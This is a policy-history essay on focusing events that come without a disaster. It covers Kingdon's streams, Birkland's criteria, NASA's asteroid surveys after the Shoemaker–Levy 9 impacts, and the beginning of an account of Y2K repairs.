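# Focusing Events Without a Disaster: Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9, Y2K, H5N1 and AI Capability Demonstrations

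## Focusing events and why most of them are disasters

A focusing event draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem, which they may then act on. The term comes from political science, and most of the standard examples are disasters. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of crude oil. Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on a law about cleaning up oil spills. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) recounts how public anger at the damage ended the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Legislators had known of the hazard throughout those fourteen years, but they passed the law only after the spill.

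This habit is puzzling because the policy comes too late for the first victims. In *Getting Ready for Disaster*, Rob DeLeo, a political scientist who studies how governments prepare, gave Murphy some reasons for it. He said that spending on relief far exceeds spending on preparation in most fields because governments hesitate to commit scarce money to a problem that may never arrive. People also find it hard to think about the future when they have immediate demands to deal with. Officials want to see results from their spending, and planning for a new disease can rarely show them any.

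Sometimes, though, governments act before a disaster. After fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter in July 1994, US politicians took a new interest in asteroids that might hit Earth. In the late 1990s governments and companies fixed software that would misread the year 2000, a problem known as Y2K. In 2005 governments drew up plans for a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, a virus that killed poultry and a small number of people but did not spread easily between people. In 1997 a team of US government hackers attacked the Pentagon's networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver, which helped put cyber defence on the agenda.

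These are anticipatory focusing events, which drew policy attention to a future harm while doing little or no harm themselves. Such an event may be a near-miss, in which luck or a last barrier prevented serious harm. It may also be a capability demonstration, meaning a release, test or exercise that shows what a technology or an attacker can do. Eligible Receiver was a capability demonstration, and so, arguably, were the releases of ChatGPT and later AI models. People who debate the dangers of AI use a related term, "warning shot", for an incident with limited harm that observers take as evidence of a much larger danger.

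Governments can also act on early warnings that prove wrong, or fail to prepare adequately after accurate ones. In 1976 the United States vaccinated tens of millions of people against a swine flu that never spread widely. In 2004 officials rehearsed their response to a hurricane striking New Orleans, in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, and a year later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city.

### Kingdon's streams and the policy window

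John Kingdon, an American political scientist, coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He wanted to know why some subjects reach the government's agenda and others do not. He started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move separately and meet partly by chance. Kingdon grouped these elements into three streams, which Signé (2026) describes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review for the Brookings Institution. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think the government should address. The policy stream contains proposals that analysts, academics and officials develop, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood.

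The streams usually run independently. A policy window is the short period when attention, an available solution and political will coincide. In 1989 the oil spill drew attention, the stalled bills of the previous fourteen years provided a solution, and public anger created the political will.

Somebody still has to connect the problem to a solution. Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur, someone who keeps a proposal ready and pushes it when a window opens. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, entrepreneurs do this by showing that the solution they already favour fits a problem people are currently discussing. The solution is often older than the problem it is used to solve, so a government that seems to have responded to an event with remarkable speed may have adopted an existing proposal.

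Kingdon placed focusing events in the problem stream, as one of three ways officials learn that something is wrong. The other two are feedback from existing programmes and indicators, which are measures of a problem, such as case counts, that build up over time. Indicators and feedback often leave officials unmoved, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Kingdon as saying that a problem then needs "a little push". The push can be a crisis or disaster, "a powerful symbol that catches on", or a policymaker's personal experience. Only a crisis or disaster necessarily harms the public, so Kingdon's definition never confined focusing events to disasters, and a comet hitting another planet could count as a powerful symbol.

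A focusing event does not guarantee policy change. Signé, summarising Birkland's later work, writes that its effect depends on whether the public already cared about the field, whether the event's causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Research reviewed by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, and that windows open as experience of similar events accumulates. Events can also dominate the agenda without changing policy. American school shootings regularly do this, because rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Some later versions of Kingdon's framework therefore split the window into an agenda window, in which a proposal emerges, and a decision window, in which the parties and veto holders decide what happens to it.

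The framework's popularity has led researchers to use its terms loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, but only 334 had abstracts that claimed to apply it. They also repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers use Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing his definitions. Comparing events as different as a comet impact and a computer fault requires stricter definitions.

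### Birkland's definition, and the cases that fit it badly

Thomas Birkland, who wrote *After Disaster*, defined a potential focusing event in terms that researchers could measure. Such an event is sudden, relatively rare, and "harmful or revealing the possibility of future harms". The actual or possible harm falls on a definable place or on a community with a shared interest. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

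Under the definition's clause about future harms, an event can qualify without having victims. A successful mock attack on a military network qualifies because it reveals a possible harm as well as a real attack would.

Suddenness and simultaneity are harder to satisfy. DeLeo and colleagues applied the definition strictly to COVID-19, point by point. The pandemic was rare and plainly harmful. But it was not sudden for Washington, since the World Health Organization declared an emergency about a month after China reported the first cluster of cases. It was also global rather than confined to a particular place. And officials knew before most of the public did. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its emergency structure on 7 January 2020, while widespread press coverage began only in February and March. On this reading, COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event, even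 though it dominated Congress for most of 2020.

The anticipatory cases fit the definition of a focusing event no better. Astronomers predicted the Jupiter impacts more than a year ahead, and the danger they brought to mind, an asteroid striking the Earth, threatens no particular place. Programmers knew about two-digit years long before most officials or the public took an interest, and the date of the Y2K failure was known in advance. H5N1 built up case by case over several years while health agencies watched. Eligible Receiver was sudden, since the attack took only days, but it was secret, and officials knew the result well before the public did.

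Most recognized focusing events are disasters partly because researchers looked for them among disasters. Birkland built his theory from earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, so naturally the criteria describe events like those. One could apply the criteria and conclude that none of these cases was a focusing event, but that conclusion may reflect the kinds of events he started from.

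The predominance of disasters among focusing events is partly real, however. Birkland also studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Its effects were intangible compared with the visible damage from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and it led to less concrete policy changes. This is only weak evidence that visible harm accounts for much of an event's influence on policy, because nuclear power was already a far more polarised subject, which could also explain the difference.

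DeLeo and colleagues report that events also carry more influence when the people responsible can claim that nobody could have foreseen them, since the blame then moves from human failing to chance. An early warning removes that excuse, so an official who takes up the warning also takes on the blame for whatever follows. This may be one more reason why so few officials do.

### Anticipatory problems and slow indicators

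In *Anticipatory Policymaking*, DeLeo calls the neglected cases anticipatory problems. These lie in the future and cause concern now because they could lead to a catastrophe, while ordinary policy problems become visible through harm that is already happening. DeLeo studied how American institutions handled nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming, and Birkland endorsed the book as a corrective to the idea that policymakers simply wait for a disaster.

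DeLeo places more hope in indicators than in focusing events. He told Murphy that focusing events are reactive and that feedback exists only where a programme is already running, whereas a count of cases can start to rise while the harm is still small. But officials must still come to see the rise as a sign of an approaching crisis, and there are usually groups with an interest in persuading them otherwise.

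The line between an event and an indicator is less sharp than this suggests. DeLeo and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, and they sort outbreaks by how fast cases accumulate and how long the episode lasts. The Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s were slow and short, and American policymakers mostly ignored them. SARS, in 2003, was fast and short, which is the usual pattern of a natural disaster. COVID-19 was fast and long, and the public came to treat it as a single event, attending to milestones such as the hundred-thousandth death and much less to the daily counts. Bird flu was slow and long. A build-up of that kind gives legislators time, and American policymakers used it to reconsider the liability laws for vaccines and the way government organises itself in a health emergency. (The study's statistical model also links rising bird-flu counts with more talk of emerging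 diseases in Congress.)

The same study gives a reason to doubt that legislators learn more from disasters than from other focusing events. It lists eleven laws on COVID-19 that Congress passed between March and August 2020. They funded relief, testing and treatment, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none was aimed at preventing the next pandemic. The study was done early in the pandemic, so it doesn't cover what Congress did later. Still, legislators in the middle of a disaster have to respond to it, whereas in 1998 nobody needed relief from Y2K.

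Y2K fits poorly even on the continuum, because it had no rising case count and no single event that drew attention to it. It was forecast for a specific date, which is true of few other dangers.

### Five questions for every case

Different sorts of signal call for a common test, or it becomes easy to call any of them a success. The same five questions apply to each case, including the recent ones that involve AI:

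1. What was the signal, and how much harm did it do?
2. Was a solution ready?
3. Who pushed it?
4. What did governments adopt (a study, a plan, money or a law), and what remained about five years later, or remains now for recent cases?
5. What else could explain the response?

A report on these events should state how much harm each one caused, because "no disaster" is rarely quite true. H5N1 had killed people by 2005, and an AI incident may do real damage to a single company. Vividness does not reliably make up for the absence of harm, and laboratory experiments have found that a near-miss can reassure people instead of alarming them. An event's effect may also depend on when it happens. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compares Google searches for eighteen hurricanes, six from before COVID-19, six from during it and six from after. Public attention was significantly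 lower in both later periods. Six storms per period is a small sample, and searches measure public curiosity but are weak evidence of officials' attention. If the finding holds, an event in 2026 would need to be more striking than one in 1994 to draw the same public attention.

Having a solution ready matters because attention shifts quickly and solutions take time to develop. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, warns that once attention lurches to a problem, it is too late to produce a new solution. An idea alone is not enough, since Signé's review lists technical feasibility, a fit with prevailing values and an acceptable cost among the conditions for success.

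Asking who pushed for a measure is partly asking about motives. An entrepreneur may be a scientist, a legislator or a lobbyist, and may have wanted the measure for reasons that have little to do with the event. Signé also cites work by Khanal and colleagues on large technology companies, which can promote some problems over others, offer their own products as the answer and pay for lobbying. In the AI cases, a company that stages a capability demonstration may also have a policy proposal ready.

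Adoption can mean anything from a study, which commits a government to very little, to a law, which commits it to rather more, with plans and money in between. A government may announce any of these when public interest is at its height. Follow-through is the money, staff and legal duties that remain after attention has faded. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that attention to a public problem passes through five stages: only specialists worry, the public becomes alarmed, people realize what a remedy would cost, interest declines, and the problem largely drops from view. He thought that problems that had been through this "issue-attention cycle" nearly always kept more attention and effort than problems that had not.

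Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on American government. They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which federal organisations were created, replaced or ended. Activity fell after the peak decade but stayed above its earlier level. In five fields they could compare, including defence, welfare and transport, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it. An organisation can survive without doing much, and Peters and Hogwood concede that reorganisations sometimes leave the work unchanged, so the money and the legal duties need checking as well as the office. Five years is an arbitrary interval, but by then the first enthusiasm has run out, and usually the first budget has too.

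Preparation that prevents a harm looks unnecessary because the harm never appears, which is known as the preparedness paradox. But a harm may also fail to appear because it was never coming, and it can be hard to tell which is the case. DeLeo noted that nobody could test the bird-flu plans in an outbreak, because none occurred.

Rival explanations for the response are easier to look for, since they leave traces in the record. A government might have acted because of an election, a real disaster in a neighbouring field, an indicator that had been rising for years, or an industry that wanted the rules. Public alarm may matter less than it seems. Signé describes research by Schiff in which American policymakers' attention to AI followed public attention on social media only when the discussion concerned the economy. Congress did not follow public discussion of AI ethics, although its own interest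 in the subject was growing.

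## Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 and the asteroid surveys

In 1990, Congress first asked NASA to study the danger of a comet or asteroid hitting the Earth. Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter four years later, in July 1994, and NASA's search programme dates from 1998. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Landis, Johnson and Fast of NASA, places the programme's founding in the wake of the collision. It comes close to a simpler account, in which the public saw what such a collision could do and Congress then told NASA to find whatever might hit the Earth.

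Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's. *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* (Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues, 1995), from a committee led by the planetary scientist Eugene Shoemaker, estimated that about 2,000 of them were more than a kilometre wide and that astronomers had found only 7 per cent of these. It put the chance that an undiscovered one would hit the Earth within an average American's lifetime at about one in a thousand. The dust from such an impact could ruin harvests around the world. In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, Chapman (1998) told Congress that an American is about as likely to die from an impact as in an airliner crash, with a chance of one in 20,000 for each, a comparison he had worked out with his fellow astronomer David Morrison. The risk from impacts is that high because a single one,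 though rare, could kill a large part of humanity.

Astronomers who have tracked an asteroid can calculate its path decades ahead, whereas seismologists cannot say when an earthquake will strike. A thorough search for asteroids would therefore either rule out most of the risk or give governments years to respond to one on a collision course. Such a search was an obvious step to take, and it cost little compared with most kinds of disaster preparation.

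### The proposal before the comet

Scientists had the outline of a plan by 1981. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) describes a workshop that NASA convened that summer in Snowmass, Colorado, chaired by Shoemaker. The participants estimated the risk, heard a proposal for a search telescope, and discussed destroying an approaching object with nuclear explosives. They drafted a 90-page report that was never published. Some people suspected that NASA had suppressed it because of the nuclear proposals, but Chapman interviewed several of those involved and concluded that Shoemaker had been too busy to finish it.

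Chapman's history is the fullest account of these years, but he was a participant. He and Morrison wrote *Cosmic Catastrophes* (1989), a popular book that publicised the Snowmass findings, and he calls his chapter in it a critical influence on politicians. His sequence of events mostly agrees with the official documents, but his judgements about causes deserve more caution.

In 1989 astronomers discovered that a small asteroid, later named Asclepius, had recently passed the Earth. NASA called this a near miss in a press release and claimed that the asteroid would have struck if it had arrived six hours earlier. Newspapers around the world ran the story, and the event first brought the asteroid hazard to public notice. The claim was wrong, because the asteroid's orbit does not quite intersect the Earth's. Chapman adds that many asteroids pass much closer without anyone noticing, so this was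 not really a near miss.

That year Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff at the invitation of the House Space Caucus. One of them, Terry Dawson, worked for George Brown, a California Democrat with a physics degree who chaired the House science committee until the Republicans took over the House in 1995. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the professional society of aerospace engineers, then lobbied Congress for a better search. Its members stood to gain from new space projects. In September 1990, at Brown's request, Dawson added a passage to NASA's authorization bill, which sets the agency's policy and spending limits. The passage directed NASA to organise two studies, one on finding asteroids much faster and one on deflecting or destroying them.

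Morrison chaired the study on finding Earth-crossing asteroids. His committee took the name "Spaceguard" from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, in which the world sets up an asteroid watch only after an impact in northern Italy. The committee's 1992 report proposed a network of six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors, which would find 90 per cent of the Earth-crossing asteroids wider than a kilometre over 25 years. The network would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, though Landis and colleagues put the running cost at up to $15 million. Comets arriving from the outer solar system for the first time are much harder to find in advance, and the committee estimated that they made up about a quarter of the danger. It therefore claimed that if a completed survey found nothing on a collision course, the hazard would fall by a factor of four.

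The deflection study did the cause a good deal of harm. It met in early 1992 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Its prominent participants included Edward Teller, a physicist behind the hydrogen bomb, and his protégé Lowell Wood. Both had promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" programme for shooting down Soviet missiles. Wood and his co-authors had argued that very small asteroids were a great danger because they arrive often, and many of the weapons researchers had prepared talks on hitting them with missile-defence technology. Chapman and other astronomers objected that these objects burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere and that the real danger came from large ones. Teller also wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a bomb.

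The organisers kept the press out, which made reporters keener to find out what had happened. Their stories raised the suspicion that weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy now that the Cold War had ended. The astronomer Carl Sagan added the more serious objection that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, so the defence might be more dangerous than the hazard.

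Ridicule was also a problem, which astronomers called the "giggle factor". Columnists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for raising the subject in a speech. In early 1993 a poll by the psychologist Paul Slovic found that only a quarter of the American public had heard of the impact hazard, and that respondents were wary of plans to address it, especially military ones. At a House hearing that March, Brown told colleagues that he expected scepticism, since no asteroid had ever killed any of their friends, relatives or constituents. *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison 1999) reprints Brown's speech.

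NASA did as little as it could. It printed few copies of the two reports and issued no press releases. Wesley Huntress, who ran its solar system programme, thought the search competed with the basic research he favoured. In 1992 the agency reportedly offered $1.5 million for better searches, but it handed out less than $500,000 the following year. By mid-1994 Brown had a costed plan and a committee willing to back it, but NASA, which would have to carry out the plan, did not want to.

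### The impacts and the House amendment

Shoemaker, his wife Carolyn and the amateur astronomer David Levy discovered the comet in early 1993, when it was already orbiting Jupiter. Chapman reports that NASA gave the Shoemakers nothing for their search that year, though it later took some of the credit.

Fragments of the comet struck Jupiter between 16 and 22 July 1994. They released energy equivalent to millions of megatons of TNT and left dark clouds about as large as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. Many people followed the images on the World Wide Web, which was then new, and the story made headlines for a week. Nobody was harmed, and the event barely changed the estimated risk to Earth, because such impacts are at least a thousand times more frequent on Jupiter. Chapman believes that the public nevertheless stopped thinking of impacts as a theoretical curiosity. He cites no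 later poll to compare with Slovic's, so this is the impression of an interested observer.

The House science committee quickly approved an amendment to NASA's authorization bill directing the agency to identify and catalogue, within ten years and "to the extent practicable", all comets and asteroids wider than a kilometre that cross the Earth's orbit. NASA was to coordinate with the Defense Department and foreign space agencies, and to send Congress a plan.

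The timing shows that little of this was a reaction to the pictures. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *H.R. 4489--NASA Authorization Act, fiscal years 1995 and 1996* (1994) lists sessions on the bill on 12, 13 and 20 July. If Chapman is right that the request came before the impacts had ended, members acted either before the first fragment fell or halfway through the week of impacts. Brown's staff already had the 1992 proposal and knew from the astronomers' forecast when the public would be paying attention, an advantage that policy entrepreneurs hardly ever have with a disaster.

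In August NASA announced an eight-member committee, chaired by Shoemaker, to write the plan by 1 February 1995. The agency described this as a response to direction from Congress. The 1994 text almost certainly never became law, though later accounts often treat it as one. Morrison labels the 1990 passage "as enacted" but calls the 1994 text an amendment to the House version of the bill. According to the index of congressional proceedings in govinfo's *Space Policy*, a House committee reported the bill on 3 August and a Senate committee did so on 28 September, late in an election year. When the House approved another NASA authorization in 2000, Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the science committee, complained in a statement carried by SpaceNews that it had been "too long" since the authorizing committees had set space policy. His remark is only indirect evidence. Chapman's advice to Congress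 in June 1998 is stronger evidence, because he urged members to write the survey into law, which would have made no sense if they had already done so in 1994.

NASA could appoint a committee without a new law, and it did so while the bill was still pending. Paying for telescopes was a larger commitment.

### Why the 1995 plan stalled

Shoemaker's committee produced a much cheaper plan than Morrison's had. The savings came from improvements in charge-coupled devices (CCDs), the electronic light detectors that were replacing photographic film in telescopes. Research sponsored by the US Air Force had recently produced large CCDs with close to the theoretical limit of sensitivity, so fewer and smaller telescopes could do the work. The committee proposed using two dedicated telescopes with mirrors of about two metres, one of which was already under construction, and one or two smaller existing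 telescopes.

Shoemaker and colleagues estimated that this network would find 60 to 70 per cent of the kilometre-sized objects on short orbits within a decade and more than 90 per cent five years later. With help from the Air Force and other countries, it could reach 90 per cent by 2006. Continuing to spend about $1 million a year would find roughly a quarter of the objects in ten years and would not reach 90 per cent until the middle of the twenty-first century.

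The plan would cost NASA $24 million over the first five years and about $3.5 million a year after that, which comes to a little over $41 million for ten years and about $60 million for fifteen. Chapman told Congress in 1998 that the $60 million covered fifteen years, but his history describes the plan as a ten-year programme at that cost, and others have repeated the figure.

Chapman gives several reasons why nothing came of it. Shoemaker, in demand after the impacts, was overcommitted again, and his group finished in the summer of 1995, months after the deadline. By then the public had lost interest in the comet. The Republicans had won the House in November 1994, so Brown no longer chaired the committee and Dawson no longer worked there. NASA sent the report to Congress in August 1995 but recommended against starting the survey, citing pressure on its budget. Congress held no hearings.

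NASA's refusal was probably the most important of these. Chapman saw no notable difference between the parties over asteroids, and a Republican later led the criticism of NASA for neglecting them. NASA paid for its searches mainly from a planetary astronomy grants programme worth about $10 million a year. The first year of Shoemaker's plan would have taken more than two-fifths of that, though the sum looks small for a space agency. Other astronomers competing for the same grants already complained that hunting for dangerous asteroids was not basic research. Unless Congress provided new money, the plan would take funding from the scientists whose support NASA's managers needed.

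### The false alarm, the films and the 1998 goal

NASA's attitude to asteroid surveys began to soften before any new alarm. Two bright comets, Hyakutake in 1996 and Hale-Bopp in 1997, revived interest in objects passing near the Earth. At about the same time NASA's administrator, Dan Goldin, was reconsidering the agency's basic aims. At a meeting in May 1997, managers and advisers added the theme of "Destiny" to that of "Origins", and a possible impact ranked high among the things that might decide humanity's destiny. NASA's space science office then added to its strategic plan a goal of finding 90 per cent of the asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years. The goal came with little money, perhaps because some officials thought the existing searches would be enough. Early in 1998 Carl Pilcher, the acting head of solar system exploration, decided to do more and called a panel of experts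 to a meeting in Houston on 17 March.

Six days before the meeting, on 11 March, an astronomer announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, might hit the Earth in 2028. Others took the announcement to mean a probability of more than one in a thousand, and the story made front pages around the world. Astronomers withdrew the warning the next day, and newspapers reported that fresh data had removed the danger. Chapman told Congress, however, that the measurements that proved the asteroid safe had been on the internet for two and a half months, but the few astronomers funded to study new discoveries had not looked at them closely. Once the announcement appeared, colleagues checked them and ruled out a collision within hours.

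An error like this could have discredited the whole subject, but Chapman used it to argue for funding, telling Congress that a survey needed people to check orbits as well as telescopes to find asteroids. The House subcommittee on space hastily arranged a hearing for 21 May. By then *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet heading for the Earth, was in cinemas, and *Armageddon*, with an asteroid the size of Texas as the threat, followed in July.

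Legislators at the hearing were unusually united, according to a summary, *Asteroids* (1998). Dana Rohrabacher, the Republican chairman, praised Brown for his years of pushing the government to act and criticised NASA for spending less than Shoemaker's committee had recommended. Hall asked whether it would take a calamity before anyone took the matter seriously. Pilcher replied that NASA had doubled its search budget to $3 million a year, would continue to spend at least that much, and was on track to find 90 per cent of the large objects. He rejected only one of the Shoemaker recommendations, a new two-metre telescope, because he expected upgrades to existing telescopes to be enough. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos testified that the budget was still a third to a half too low.

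In July NASA (1998) announced a Near-Earth Object Program Office at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California to find at least 90 per cent of the estimated 2,000 large objects by the end of the next decade.

Sources disagree about who set that goal. Landis and colleagues write that Congress directed NASA to meet it in 1998. In *Testimony of Lindley Johnson, Senate Science, Technology, and Space Hearing* (2004), Johnson told senators that NASA ran the programme at the request of Congress. The two accounts are not independent, because Johnson managed the programme and is one of Landis's co-authors.

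The records from 1998 contradict them. At the hearing, Pilcher said the goal was an objective in NASA's strategic plan, and Chapman testified that NASA had recently adopted it but that it had no funding yet. Rohrabacher ended the hearing by asking each witness for a plan of action. In *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, Chapman (1998) again said that NASA had adopted the goal, and he asked Congress to require NASA to carry out the survey in full and to fund it separately from existing research. That October he could report only that draft legislation contained some language from the hearing. NASA therefore set the goal itself, and Congress pressed the agency to fund the survey.

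The confusion is understandable because the goal combined earlier proposals. The one-kilometre size and the ten-year deadline match the committee's 1994 amendment, but the amendment's target was all the objects. The 90 per cent figure came from the scientists' reports.

### How much credit the comet deserves

Money is a better guide to NASA's commitment than announcements are. The figures below come from Chapman, Shoemaker and colleagues and *Asteroids*.

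| Year | What NASA was asked for, or spent | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Spaceguard network (proposal) | $50 million to build, then about $10 million a year |
| 1993 | New search grants (spent) | Less than $0.5 million |
| 1995 | Shoemaker plan (proposal) | $24 million over five years, then about $3.5 million a year |
| 1995 | All NASA searches (spent) | About $1 million a year |
| 1998 | All NASA searches before the increase (spent) | $1.4 million to $1.8 million a year |
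| 1998 | All NASA searches after the increase (promised) | $3 million a year |

In the first three years after the impacts, annual spending rose by less than a million dollars. Chapman writes that the topic might have languished in 1994 without the comet, but he also says it languished in 1995. Responses elsewhere were mixed. The Council of Europe's assembly passed a resolution in March 1996 urging governments to support a search. Australia closed its search programme the same year, even though it was important for tracking objects from the southern hemisphere, and kept it closed despite international pressure.

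The comet had some lasting effect. It turned a request for studies into a demand for a catalogue with a deadline. It also led NASA to commission a new plan from Shoemaker just as better detectors had made a survey affordable. Rohrabacher measured NASA against that plan in 1998. Without the comet, he would have had only the older and much more expensive one.

Brown has a better claim to be the indispensable figure. He and Dawson obtained the 1990 studies, held the 1993 hearing and had a proposal waiting in July 1994. The plan lost its backing in Congress when its sponsors lost control of the committee, though NASA's objections might have stopped it anyway. Brown was a classic policy entrepreneur, but his case shows the limits of the role. In four years as chairman he could make NASA write reports but not buy telescopes.

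The 1997 XF11 alert was the event closest in time to the new money, but NASA had apparently already set its goal, and Pilcher had already called his panel, when the alert went out. The scare brought Congress back to the subject, and the prospect of a hostile hearing may well have helped Pilcher find the money. It is impossible to say how much he would have found without the scare.

The falling price of searching may have mattered more than any of the three. Morrison's network would have cost $50 million before it found anything. By 1998 the Air Force had paid for the best detectors, and LINEAR, a search run by a military research laboratory in New Mexico, was making more than half the world's new discoveries. NASA could join in by refurbishing existing telescopes. A programme costing $3 million a year needed only a willing official and some political cover, but a $50 million one would have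 needed a champion in the White House or the support of the whole Congress. If the comet had struck Jupiter in 1984, before those detectors existed, it would probably have led to little more than a report.

### From the first goal to NEO Surveyor

Five years after the impacts, NASA had a programme office, a ten-year goal and roughly three times the search budget of 1995, but still no legal duty to search. The programme lasted anyway. Fifteen ground-based telescopes have taken part since 1998, most of them older instruments that needed upgrading. Bolden told Congress in *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing* that the number of known near-Earth objects had grown from a few hundred to nearly 10,000 in fifteen years. The total has since passed 30,000, and Landis and colleagues credit NASA-funded searches with more than 98 per cent of the discoveries.

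They date the completion of the 90 per cent goal to the end of 2010, about two years late. That percentage depends on an estimate of how many objects exist, so it is inexact. None of the large objects found so far threatens the Earth in the foreseeable future. The search is a rare exception to the preparedness paradox because, although it prevented no impact, it had a clear benefit in showing that most of the feared objects were never going to hit.

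Congress finally wrote a survey into law in 2005, as part of that year's NASA authorization act. Brown had died in July 1999, but the House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) records that a Republican-led committee approved the bill bearing his name without amendment. The act required NASA to find 90 per cent of the objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Objects of that size are far more numerous and much fainter than the kilometre-sized ones. NASA had shown little enthusiasm for such a task. SpaceNews reported that a witness at one House hearing said the agency did not think it should have a role in any further search unless the work had to be done from space.

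NASA missed the 2020 deadline. More than 60 per cent of the objects were still undiscovered when Landis and colleagues wrote, more than two decades into the survey. This is partly because some asteroids spend decades in positions that telescopes on the ground cannot easily observe, and others approach from the direction of the Sun. Astronomers proposed NEOCam, an infrared space telescope that would find many of them. NASA passed it over in a 2015 competition for science missions, ten years after Congress had made the survey a legal duty. NASA later revived the design as a planetary defence mission called NEO Surveyor.

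That change of priorities came about partly because of an asteroid that blew up over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. The shock wave injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, and the publisher's description of *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022) presents the agency's new responsibility as following the explosion. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos to change its orbit, a modest, non-nuclear version of the experiment Teller had wanted thirty years earlier. An account of the comet's influence up to the present would also have to give Chelyabinsk some of the credit.

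The new office faced an alert like the one over XF11 when astronomers calculated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. This time there was a procedure, which Nicola Fox, NASA's head of science, later described to a House subcommittee, according to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*. NASA notified other American agencies and the United Nations, astronomers kept observing, and by early 2025 they had ruled out a significant threat. The probability was higher than the one that caused the panic of 1998, but it was calculated correctly and later changed because of new observations.

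NEO Surveyor had still not launched in late October 2026. On 26 October, NASA (2026) published a photograph of a technician inspecting its six-metre-tall sunshade, which will keep the telescope cool and supply its power. Landis and colleagues had given 2027 as the launch year. The mission's funding depends on a wider dispute over NASA's science budget. According to *Trump celebrates launch of Roman Space Telescope*, early budget documents from the Trump administration in April 2025 proposed cutting NASA's science funding by about half. Congress instead passed a roughly flat budget of $24.4 billion for the whole agency for fiscal year 2026, which does not guarantee money for any one mission. Landis and colleagues estimate that NEO Surveyor, working with large telescopes on the ground, could finish the 140-metre survey within a decade of its launch. If it launches in 2027, the survey could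 finish as late as 2037, seventeen years after the deadline that Congress set in Brown's name.

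## The Year 2000 computer problem

NASA could miss Congress's 2020 deadline for finishing its survey of smaller asteroids because nothing in particular would happen on that date, but nobody could postpone 1 January 2000. For decades programmers had stored only the last two digits of the year, so computers could not distinguish 2000 from 1900, and nobody knew how much would stop working when "99" became "00". Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the Y2K problem. The date then passed with few serious failures, and people still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster or none was coming.

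### The fault and its repairs

Computer memory was extremely expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved some by leaving the century out of dates. They expected the problem to disappear as owners updated their machines and software, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Many owners kept the old programs instead. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies from the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, describes government systems that were 20 to 25 years old, poorly documented and often written in obsolete languages.

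A benefits program that stores years as two digits might calculate people's ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1960, it correctly calculates 98 − 60 = 38 in 1998, but in 2000 it calculates 00 − 60 = −60. It may then reject the claim, stop running, or drop the minus sign and treat a 40-year-old as a 60-year-old. Comparisons also go wrong, because 00 is smaller than 99. A licence that expires in 2000 appears to have expired already, and the newest records in a file look like the oldest.

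The thorough repair was to expand the date field, so that 600315 (15 March 1960) became 19600315. This made each record two characters longer and shifted everything after the date by two places, so programmers had to find and change every program that read the file. A program they missed would read the last two digits of the date as the start of the next item, such as an account number. *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, a 1998 article for programmers, advised organisations that had large applications and had not yet started repairs to avoid expansion unless they had no other choice, because it took longest and carried the highest risk of missing a program.

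Most of them could instead use "windowing", which left the stored data unchanged. The programmer chose a pivot year and added a rule for interpreting two-digit years on either side of it. With a pivot of 30, the program treats 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999 and 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. The benefits program then calculates 2000 − 1960 = 40. ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) also describes a variant that relies on the days of the week repeating every 28 years. The programmer shifts all dates back by 28 years, so 2000 becomes 72, 1960 becomes 32, and the difference is still 40.

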